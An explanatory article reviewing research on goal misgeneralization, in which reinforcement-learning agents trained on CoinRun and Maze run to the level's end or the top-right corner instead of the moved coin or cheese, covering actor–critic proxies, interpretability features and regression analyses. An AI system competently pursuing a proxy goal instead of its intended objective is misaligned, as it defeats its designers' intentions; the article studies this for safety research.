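# Why CoinRun and Maze agents go to where the reward used to be instead of the coin or cheese

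## The two games, how the agents were trained, and the question

CoinRun and Maze are simple video games that researchers use to train and test AI agents. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a side-view level to collect a coin. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. Both belong to Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. AI safety researchers know the pair mainly because trained agents kept going to where the coin or cheese used to be after it was moved.

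Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right end, and another on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Both agents learned to reach their object. The researchers then moved the coin and the cheese. The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies and pits, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The maze agent could still find its way through the maze, but it went to the top-right corner, where there was no longer any cheese.

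### Learning to play from pixels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Here, the agent gets 10 points for touching the coin or the cheese and 0 for everything else. Touching the object also ends the episode, which is one attempt at one level. The algorithm multiplies a future reward by 0.999 for every step of waiting, so cheese 100 steps away counts for about 9 points instead of 10.

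At each step, the agents receive a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and choose one of 15 actions. They get no list of objects and no coordinates. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) uses the same 15 actions for every Procgen game, but in Maze only up, down, left and right have any effect.

Langosco and colleagues used a standard training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which works with two outputs from the network. The *actor*, or policy, gives a probability for each action, and the agent's move comes from those probabilities. The *critic* gives a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. Training alternates between play and adjustment:

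- The agent plays 256 steps in each of 256 copies of the game.
- The algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. If things went better than the estimate, it makes that action more likely in that situation, and if they went worse, less likely.
- PPO limits the size of each adjustment. With the setting used here, pushing an action's probability more than 20 percent away from its old value earns no further credit.
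- The algorithm also corrects the critic towards the reward that actually arrived, and the next round of play begins.

This went on for 200 million steps over 100,000 different levels, roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. Once training stops, the actor alone picks the moves. The critic has no further influence, and nothing forces the two outputs to agree about which situations are worth reaching. (In CoinRun they turn out not to agree, which is why the actor and the critic need separate treatment.)

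Both outputs come from one shared convolutional network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the inner workings of one of the maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They count 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters in its network. A convolutional layer passes small filters over an image and produces a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel stays roughly aligned with the picture, so a high number near the top right of the grid usually reflects something near the top right of the maze. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers each.

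The design comes from an earlier system, IMPALA, but Langosco and colleagues left out its memory component and gave the network only one frame at a time. Each move therefore depends only on the current frame, so the agent cannot remember that it has already been to the corner and found it empty. The lack of memory hardly hurts in the ordinary versions of the games, since Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen to need little or none and found that agents with and without memory scored about the same.

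### CoinRun

CoinRun is older than the rest of Procgen. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure whether agents can cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. Stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms lie between them, all deadly. A level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish. The platforms, crates and obstacles vary from level to level. The image stays centred on the character, so the coin appears only when the character gets near it.

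The 2018 version of CoinRun painted the character's speed into a corner of the image. The Procgen version, which Langosco and colleagues adapted, leaves this out, and its designers say this makes the game significantly harder. Without this information or any memory, the agent has to time its jumps from still images. It manages to do so, which suggests that training made it quite skilled.

During training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so a character that kept moving right and survived would reach both the wall and the coin. In the test levels, the coin was at a random place the character could reach.

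In the Procgen paper, the designers trained policies with the image blanked out to find the score trivially available in each game. In CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place, such a policy averaged about 5 points out of 10. Each level gives either 10 points or none, so the policy collected the coin in about half the levels without seeing anything, presumably by running right and jumping a lot. An agent needs vision for the other half, but much of what it needs to see must be saws, enemies and chasms rather than the coin.

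### Maze

The mouse starts at the bottom left. The generator builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. Mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, with padding around the smaller ones. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 500 steps, a limit documented in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses a modified version of the same game.

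Unlike CoinRun, Maze shows the whole level in every image, including the cheese. So when the mouse heads for the corner, the reason can't be that the cheese is off-screen.

The original Procgen game puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues changed this for training. In their basic experiment, the cheese was always on the top-right corner square. They also trained agents with a larger *training region*, the part of the maze where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues describe 15 of these networks, one for each $n$ from 1 to 15, trained with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right $n \times n$ squares. They mostly studied the network with $n = 5$, and most of what is known about the internals of maze agents comes from it.

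When the cheese is always on one square, an agent can earn full reward without ever responding to the cheese. When the cheese can be on any of the 25 squares in a 5 × 5 region, going to the corner brings the mouse close, but it still has to find the right square. In the test, the one-square agent heads for the corner, while the 5 × 5 agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, so a finding about one agent may not apply to the other.

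### The agents do not learn during the test

The main tests were *zero-shot*, meaning that the agents had no practice on levels with the coin or cheese moved, and their networks did not change during the tests. When the mouse reaches an empty corner, it gets no reward, but the training algorithm that would have made the move less likely is no longer running. The agent therefore learns nothing from repeating the same maze.

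The agents therefore cannot adjust during the test, so it is misleading to call them stubborn. Their behaviour in the test comes from training alone, and in the basic experiments no training level put the object anywhere but its usual place. An animal in a conditioning experiment normally keeps learning throughout, so any comparison with the agents has to allow for that.

### Goal misgeneralization

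This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call the goal rewarded in training the *intended objective*, here getting the coin or the cheese. What the agent pursues instead is a *proxy*, something that went together with the reward in training, such as "move right". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea more exact by sorting levels. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level can never give a training signal against pursuing the proxy. According to the paper, none of the levels in the basic CoinRun and Maze training were distinguishing.

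This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the CoinRun image, which corrupts the agent's input. In their CoinRun statistics, they count a run as a capability failure if the character dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. Both kinds of failure produce a low score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. The difference matters to Langosco and colleagues because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

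They also give a formal version, which replaces "looks competent" with a comparison of probabilities. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what an agent did. One explanation is that an agent was pursuing some reward function $R$. The rival explanation is a *device* $d$, an unoptimized policy that just maps observations to actions. Averaging over all the candidates of each type, with prior weights $\eta$, gives two mixtures:

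$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. Roughly, goal-seeking explains the behaviour better than reflex does, but the goal is the wrong one.

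Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20 × 20 gridworld. For trajectories that went straight to the goal's old position, the negative log-probability (lower means more likely) was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so the probability of an agent was 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability of an agent was 0.0674.

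So the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but the researchers generated those trajectories by rule to imitate each kind of failure, rather than taking them from trained agents. They did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun or Maze, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The conclusion that agents in those two games show goal misgeneralization therefore rests on observed behavior.

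### Where the experiments came from

Langosco and colleagues credit the idea for the maze to Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher who proposed in September 2019 that someone should try to produce this failure on purpose. In Hubinger's proposal, a green arrow marked the end of each training maze, and the intended objective was to reach the end. The worry was that the agent would follow the arrow after somebody moved it. Langosco and colleagues reversed the roles, making the object the intended objective and the place the proxy. Training levels that keep object and place together fit either goal equally well, so whether the agent's later behavior counts as misgeneralization depends on which goal the designer intended.

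The first public version of their work called the phenomenon *objective robustness failure*, a term found in older discussions. They took the current name, *goal misgeneralization*, from Rohin Shah and colleagues, whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. A later paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes agents that learn from pixels in 8 × 8 mazes. The goals are coloured shapes, and some mazes also contain other shapes as unrewarded distractors.

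### Is the agent captured by a cue?

Goal misgeneralization describes behaviour but doesn't explain what inside the network produces it. One possible explanation from psychology is *cue capture*, in which behaviour is drawn to a reward-predicting signal itself, even when this means missing the reward or conflicts with the goal. For example, an animal may approach and handle a signal of food instead of going to where the food arrives. At first glance, cue capture fits the agents' behaviour, because the far end of the level and the corner of the maze both predicted reward during training, and in the test the agents go there and miss the reward.

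But the coin predicted reward at least as well, yet the CoinRun agent runs past it. If reward-predicting signals capture these agents, it is odd that the most conspicuous one did not. The agent might also tend to move right without any signal drawing it. The 5 × 5 maze agent, by contrast, sometimes does go to the cheese. The question is whether the agents are captured by a cue or doing something else, and whether the answer is the same for the CoinRun actor, the CoinRun critic and the two maze agents.

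## CoinRun agents: running right when the coin is moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested the CoinRun agent on newly generated levels with the coin moved. They reported in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the 2022 paper, that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

This behavior does not depend on one particular network. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also tested an agent that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had trained for *Understanding RL Vision*. That agent had a different network and about 2 billion steps of training, ten times as many, but it too went straight to the end unless it happened to bump into the coin. So more practice with the coin in its usual place does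 not seem to help. In the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent reaches the end and the episode continues without reward until it times out.

Later descriptions tend to keep the strong wording. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that ignores the coin because it has learned to go to the end of the level. It is too strong to say that the agent ignores the coin, and the claim that it has learned to go to the end of the level is probably not quite right for the actor.

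### How often a blind agent would hit the coin

A coin placed at a random reachable spot will often lie in the path of a character running right. Even an agent that could not see coins would collect some, so the number of coins collected is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing them.

Langosco and colleagues dealt with this in the 2022 version by adding an "invisible coin" baseline, which measures how often an agent that can't see the coin would miss it, allowing for accidental hits. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, though they should have missed it about as often if the coin had no influence on them. Agents that had seen a few randomly placed coins in training missed it less often still.

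So the coin does have some effect on the agent's behaviour, though we can't tell from the comparison what kind. The agent might steer slightly towards a coin when one is close, or seeing a coin might change the timing of its jumps in a way that happens to produce more contacts. The effect is weak, because the agent still ran past many coins that it could have reached. It is therefore more accurate to say that the agent mostly disregards the coin than that it ignores the coin completely.

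### Coin, wall or simply right

In training, moving right led to both the coin and the end wall. Moving the coin separates it from the wall and from the rightward direction, but moving right still leads to the wall. The 2021 version of the paper says in one place that the agent learned to reach the far right end of the level, and in another that it learned to "move right".

The difference matters for cue capture because an agent could recognise a wall in the image and be drawn to it, but it could also move right without recognising anything at the end of the level.

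To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a permeable end wall, which the character can run through. The three candidates then predict different behaviour:

| What the agent pursues | Coin in the middle of the level | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Takes the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
| The end wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall, or comes back to it |
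| Moving right | Runs past the coin | Keeps running beyond the wall |

The researchers also asked the same question about the critic, where they could simply compare its estimates in different situations.

### The critic's estimate rises at the end, with or without a coin

Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's value estimates for each group. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

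In training, the end of the level was the best place to be, with the hazards behind the character and the 10 points a few steps away, so the rise in the critic's values towards the end is not in itself a mistake. Because of discounting, a critic that responded only to the coin would also have learned to give higher values near the end.

Once the coin is moved, however, such a critic's estimate should rise when the coin is just ahead in the middle of a level. The estimate should fall sharply at the end of a level with no coin in sight, because this agent will not go back and will collect nothing before time runs out.

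The end of the level is a much better test than the middle. In the middle, a skilled agent is already likely to finish, so a nearby coin can't add much to the critic's estimate, and averaging could easily hide a small increase. At an end wall with no coin, the correct estimate is close to zero, but the critic's estimate stayed high, which is hard to explain if it had learned to value the coin.

The result does not rule out a small response to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco followed the critic's estimate through one complete test run and thought it "plausible though not certain" that the estimate reacted to the coin. It reacted far more strongly as the character approached the far right wall. This was only one run, but the averages over 950 images show the same pattern.

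### The actor runs through the wall

The actor kept the character moving right through the permeable wall in all 114 runs where the character reached it. If those runs were independent, the true rate of stopping or turning back is probably below 3 percent.

The critic's estimates did not match this behaviour. In the typical run that Langosco and colleagues plot, the estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall, about where the coin would have been in training. The character then moved past that position. An actor that pursued the position with the highest estimate would have stayed there, or returned after overshooting.

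The researchers conclude that the two outputs learned different proxies. The critic learned to value being at the wall, which correlated with the coin, while the actor learned to move right, which correlated with getting to the wall. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Repairing the critic might therefore not repair the agent, because even if the critic had learned to value the coin correctly, the actor could still have learned a behavior that only matches the critic's estimates on training levels.

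Ordinary training does little to prevent such a split between actor and critic. On almost every training level, moving right led to higher value estimates from the critic, so an actor that moves right and avoids hazards receives much the same updates as one that looks for a wall.

The two outputs also have different uses for what is in the image. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared Procgen agents with a shared network to agents with separate networks for actor and critic. They measured how much information each network's features carried:

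- The separate actor's features held 23 percent more information than the shared features about which action the agent had just taken. They held 96 percent less about whether two frames came one after the other.
- The separate critic's features were the reverse, with 48 percent less information about the action and 324 percent more about the sequence of frames.

Langosco and colleagues' agents use a shared network to choose moves and estimate future reward, so these figures do not apply to them directly. But the general point seems to fit CoinRun well. An agent needs to know about the next saw or chasm to choose a move, and it can press right whether the end is 5 or 50 steps away. It does need to know how near the end is to estimate future reward, and a long wall is a very good sign that the end is close.

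### Is a permeable wall too strange to be a fair test?

The agents never encountered a permeable wall in training, so their behaviour at one might be due to its unfamiliarity rather than a preference for moving right.

This is a serious objection. Suppose the actor had learned to seek the wall. In training, a solid wall would have held the character in place, so the actor would have had no reason to stop pressing right on arrival. With a permeable wall, it would keep pressing right and fall through by mistake. It might not then come back, because the image stays centred on the character, so the wall is now in the left half of the picture, where the end wall never appeared in training. The actor could have learned to approach a wall on its right without learning to approach one on its left.

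Some evidence suggests that even an ordinary end wall is unfamiliar to the agent when the coin is missing. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on normal CoinRun and tested it with the coin moved. A second agent, trained on moved-coin levels, took over whenever the first agent's action probabilities suggested it was uncertain. This happened most often at the far right wall, and rarely when the first agent came across the coin in the middle of the level.

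Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises there is no coin to find. A simpler explanation is lack of practice. Successful training episodes ended at the coin, so the actor had rarely had to choose a move at the wall with nothing left to collect.

The actor and the critic still disagree, however strange the images are, because both outputs come from the same images and the actor left the position that the critic rated highest. The label "move right" is less certain, because an actor with a narrow habit of approaching walls on its right might do the same thing. "Move right" still seems the better guess, because it predicts the same behaviour before the wall, at the wall and beyond it, and a confused agent would presumably have stopped or turned round in at least a few of the 114 runs.

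The test also can't distinguish an actor that tends to move right from one that aims for the farthest point it can reach on the right, because both would run through the wall.

### Attribution maps and their limits

Langosco and colleagues also looked for the parts of the image that influence the critic's estimate, $V$. They used *attribution maps*, which colour each pixel by how strongly it influences an output of the network. For every pixel $x_i$, they computed the gradient $\partial V / \partial x_i$, which measures how much $V$ changes when that pixel changes very slightly. They averaged over the colour channels, divided each map by its largest value and blurred the result.

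The end wall stood out in these maps, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. The main text of the 2022 paper says only that the maps highlight the wall "at least as much as the coin". The caption says that the wall appears more important, but that the coin might matter somewhat too.

The published maps cover only the critic, so they provide no evidence about what the policy responds to. They therefore do not fully support an earlier summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote in a comment under the post by jbkjr and Langosco that the right wall gets far more attention than the coin from both the actor and the critic.

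There are reasons to be cautious even about the critic's maps. Saws kill the character, but they sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate, so the researchers used only the size of each value, not its sign. They also scaled each map to its own maximum, so equally strong colours on a wall in one frame and a coin in another may not mean equal influence. Finally, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to pixels, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole coin.

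*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows how such maps can mislead. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and agents are said to aim for a "tunnel" through the bricks. One agent's map lit up at the tunnel, which seemed to confirm this. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, the bright area did not follow it in the same way. They also surveyed 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on such maps, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

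They advise using the maps to find hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game. The permeable wall experiment and the comparison of images with and without coins are both tests of this kind, and they deserve more weight than the maps.

More recently, Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the attention of five CoinRun agents, including a PPO agent, as they trained. An agent with an added reward for curiosity came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects. But Pandev trained on only 10 levels and left the coin in its usual place, so attention to the coin could just as well be attention to the end of the level.

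### A readable coin feature

Hilton and colleagues' study is still the most detailed look inside a CoinRun agent. They trained the agent on the original 2018 version of the game, with the speed display, and it failed only about 1 level in 200.

Instead of attributing the critic's estimate to pixels, they attributed it to the activations in a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers. They wrote the estimate as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. The attribution is then

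$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha \odot A(x)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry. In words, the method scales the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up how much the estimate changes through each of them along the way. The parts sum exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate with the layer silent. An ordinary gradient only measures sensitivity at the end point of this path.

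That still leaves 32 channels at every position in the layer. Hilton and colleagues collected attributions from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was close to a single channel. They looked at the pieces of game images that activated each pattern most to find out what it detected.

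Using four patterns gave one detector each for saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character itself or enemies moving right. So this network did contain a coin feature, which usually raised the critic's estimate.

The feature responded to coins, but also to the speed display in the top left corner when the character was moving right at full speed. The speed display is always in the same corner, so a feature in this network can detect unrelated things in different parts of the image.

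One of the network's errors shows the coin feature affecting the critic. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, set off the network's coin detection, and the critic's estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for one step. In this agent, that estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for time. Coins in the middle of a level are a weak test because when the estimate is already 95 percent, even a convincing coin can add only a few percentage points.

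### Editing the network to hide obstacles

To check that their features mattered to the agent's behaviour, Hilton and colleagues edited the network by hand. If $v$ is the direction in the layer that corresponds to a feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{1}{\lVert v \rVert^2} v v^{T}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. They did this once for saws and once for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

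| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature made the agent run into saws about 34 times as often, with no measurable effect on how it dealt with enemies. The other edit was a little less selective because it also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction.

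Neither edit made the agent entirely blind. When the saws were actually invisible, they caused the agent to fail 32 percent of levels, so the saw edit did only about 40 percent of the possible damage. The network must have other ways of detecting saws. Information about the coin could also survive outside the one feature that is easy to read.

Hilton and colleagues did not make the same edit for the coin, so we have good evidence that the saw feature guides the agent's moves, but the evidence on the coin feature concerns only the critic's estimate. This agent ran past coins even though it had a coin detector that affected the critic.

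### Why a coin feature on normal levels does not settle the matter

On normal levels, a coin and a long wall always appear together, so the network can divide the credit between them in any way. In a toy example from Hilton and colleagues, the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give about the same results on normal levels.

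Another network could add nothing for the coin and 2 points for the wall. These networks would all play normal levels equally well, but they would value a coin on its own at 1, 3 or 0 points. Accuracy in training alone would not favour any of them.

jbkjr and Langosco therefore applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they extracted features afresh from these levels, there was no longer a single coin feature. Several features responded to coins, some of them to coins together with saws and others to coins together with coloured ground. They called the results "somewhat inconclusive" and thought that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on its surroundings.

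Hilton raised several complications. The network came from the original game, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which has no speed display, so the images were unfamiliar in more than the coin's position. The missing display might matter for the old coin feature in particular, since that feature also responded to the display. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to compute the attributions, so the old coin feature might still have had some influence, but too little for the method to select it. If its influence did fall, Hilton suspected this was partly because the feature responded less to the moved coin and partly because the critic made less use of it.

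Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to form only for things that vary enough during training, which may explain why the coin feature broke up. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and had two researchers judge what share of the features made sense. The share was about 4 to 53 percent with 100 levels and 70 to 96 percent with 100,000. Hilton and colleagues still call the hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because the judgements were subjective. But if it is right, a coin feature that works anywhere in a level would be surprising, since normal levels always place the coin beside the end wall.

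### Does any of this reach the actor?

Trinh and colleagues go further and suggest that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They trained an extra policy on moved-coin levels to decide, at each step, whether to use the agent's move or an expert agent's. A version given the raw image used the expert's move in 11.4 percent of steps with a coin present and never without one. A version given only the features in the agent's next-to-last layer used the expert's move in 6.1 percent of steps with a coin present and in 13.4 percent without, mostly near ledges.

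This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Many of the coins in these levels were on ledges, so asking for help near ledges worked well without any information about coins. The extra policy may have had that information without needing it. The next-to-last layer is also much later in the network than the layer where Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature. A network could detect a coin halfway through and discard most of the information before the end.

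The invisible-coin baseline also makes it unlikely that the network has no information about the coin, at least for the agents of Langosco and colleagues. If none reached the actor's output, those agents should have missed the coin as often as an agent that couldn't see it. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier on each layer of one agent to detect whether a coin is in view, then remove that information and see whether the agent misses more coins.

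## Maze agents: when they go to the cheese and when to the corner

The cheese has a much clearer effect on at least some Maze agents than the coin has on CoinRun agents. The agent trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region reaches it in most test mazes. The maze experiments are often summarized as showing that the mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the top-right corner, which is about right for the agent trained with the cheese always on the corner square but wrong for the 5 × 5 agent.

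### Which agents go after the cheese

Mini and colleagues found that the agents trained with the cheese on the corner square or in a 2 × 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They therefore left these two agents out when they studied what makes an agent choose the cheese, and analysed the other thirteen, whose training regions ranged from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15.

The paper gives no figures for the two smallest regions, so we don't know whether those agents never went after distant cheese or did so very rarely. The remark also doesn't cover cheese inside the 5 × 5 area, so the one-square agent might still turn aside for cheese two squares from the corner.

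It makes some sense that the 2 × 2 agent behaves like the one-square agent. A mouse in the corner of a 2 × 2 region is at most a step or two from anywhere the cheese could be, so it will find the cheese by going to the corner and moving around a little. In a 5 × 5 region, two squares that look close together can lie on different branches of the maze. To find the cheese quickly there, an agent probably has to pick the right branch before it reaches the region, so it needs to see where the cheese is.

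The 5 × 5 agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of 5,239 test mazes. Mini and colleagues had excluded every maze where the cheese lay on the way to the corner or inside the old training region, so an agent that simply headed for the corner would have missed the cheese in nearly all of the test mazes.

The average depends on the mix of maze sizes. Everything is closer together in small mazes, so a test set with more large mazes would presumably give a lower figure. There is also no "invisible cheese" baseline like the one for the coin, but it is hard to believe that accidental hits could account for a figure near 71 percent.

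### The decision square

The direct routes from the mouse's starting square to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually start out the same, then split at the *decision square*. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and the mouse's route is little evidence of whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner.

Mini and colleagues picked 10,000 mazes at random and let the agent play each one once. They discarded the unsuitable mazes and recorded whether the agent reached the cheese in each of the remaining 5,239.

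The 5 × 5 agent had very little practice choosing between cheese and a corner that were both far away. The decision square is where the routes to the cheese and the corner part. In a 2023 follow-up post, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, two members of the same team, point out that in almost every training maze with a decision square, that square was inside the 5 × 5 region. So the cheese and the corner were both a few steps away when the mouse chose between them, and it had usually already crossed the maze. In a test maze, the routes may part near the start, with the cheese and the corner far off in different directions, and training did not determine what the agent should do in that case.

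### Eleven candidate distances

After watching videos of the agent, the team suspected that the mouse goes to the cheese when the cheese is near the mouse or near the top right. To check this, they defined eleven measurements of each maze. Ten are distances between two landmarks, either in a straight line or in steps along the maze. The eleventh is the distance from the bottom-left corner of the whole game grid to the cheese, a cruder measure of how far up and to the right the cheese is.

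They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It estimates the probability that the mouse gets the cheese as

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_k x_k)}}$$

where the $x$ values are the distances and the $b$ values are coefficients fitted to the data. A negative coefficient means that the mouse gets the cheese less often as that distance grows. The version used here also penalises large coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful variables towards zero. The researchers fitted the coefficients on 80 percent of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest.

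Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4 percent of the time, so a distance is useful only if predictions based on it are right more often than that. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions using each distance alone.

| Distance between | Straight line | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5 × 5 region | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1 | 75.4 |
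| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| Decision square and top-right 5 × 5 region | 70.8 | 70.8 |

The six distances that involve the cheese all beat the baseline and have negative coefficients. The four that don't involve the cheese are no better than guessing, and neither is the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the grid, at 71.3 percent.

### Handling distances that overlap

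The six useful distances are strongly correlated. Cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line, so it's hard to tell from a regression which of the two matters. Dan Braun, a reader of the team's first post, had warned that when variables are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading.

A common measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor. For variable $j$ it is

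$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of that variable's variation that the other variables can predict. Values above about 4 are a warning sign. With all six distances in the regression, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right scored about 108, so each was more than 99 percent predictable from the rest. That is unsurprising, because one measures the distance to the corner square and the other to the region around it.

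A statistician whom the team consulted suggested a practical test. The researchers put all six distances into one regression, repeated it on 2,000 random splits of the data, and looked for variables that kept the same sign they had on their own. Three did so reliably:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
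- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The published accounts differ on two small points. In the joint regression, Peli and Alex give the last of these variables a coefficient of −0.523, while the paper's appendix gives +0.523. The plus sign must be a misprint, because the accompanying text lists this variable among those that never changed sign. For a further check on 200 random subsets of the variables, Mini and colleagues report that none of the three ever changed sign, but Peli and Alex report a few changes for the distance from the cheese to the corner.

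A regression on only these three distances predicts the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 84.1 percent for a regression on all six. It makes a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some errors are unavoidable because the agent draws each move at random from its action probabilities, so it may act differently in the same maze on different runs.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy if left out |
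|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The researchers warn against reading much into the size of the coefficients. The last column is more informative. The distance from the cheese to the corner clearly matters, since accuracy falls by 6.5 points without it. It also has almost no overlap with the other two distances (variance inflation factor 1.05). The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so leaving out either one lowers accuracy very little because the other largely replaces it.

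Hand-edited mazes give better evidence than the regressions that the number of steps affects the agent's choice. The team lengthened the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move at the decision square instead of counting how often the mouse arrived. This matters because a longer route also gives the mouse more chances to go astray. If it made the right move 98 percent of the time and a single mistake lost the cheese, it would complete a 5-step route 90 percent of the time and a 30-step route only 55 percent of the time, even if distance had no effect on its choices.

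The mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is near the top right and few steps away. Peli and Alex suggest that this is because moves towards the cheese earned reward in training when the cheese was near both the mouse and the corner, and the tendency to make such moves seems to weaken as the situation becomes less like training. They also found that the effect changes fairly smoothly, with no sharp cutoff distance at which the mouse stops responding to the cheese.

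### What the extra variables may be picking up

Adding a fourth distance to the three improves the predictions somewhat, but its coefficient usually has the opposite sign from when that distance is used alone. For example, the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square gets a positive coefficient, as if the agent were more attracted to cheese that is more steps from the corner. Peli and Alex treat these effects as uninterpretable.

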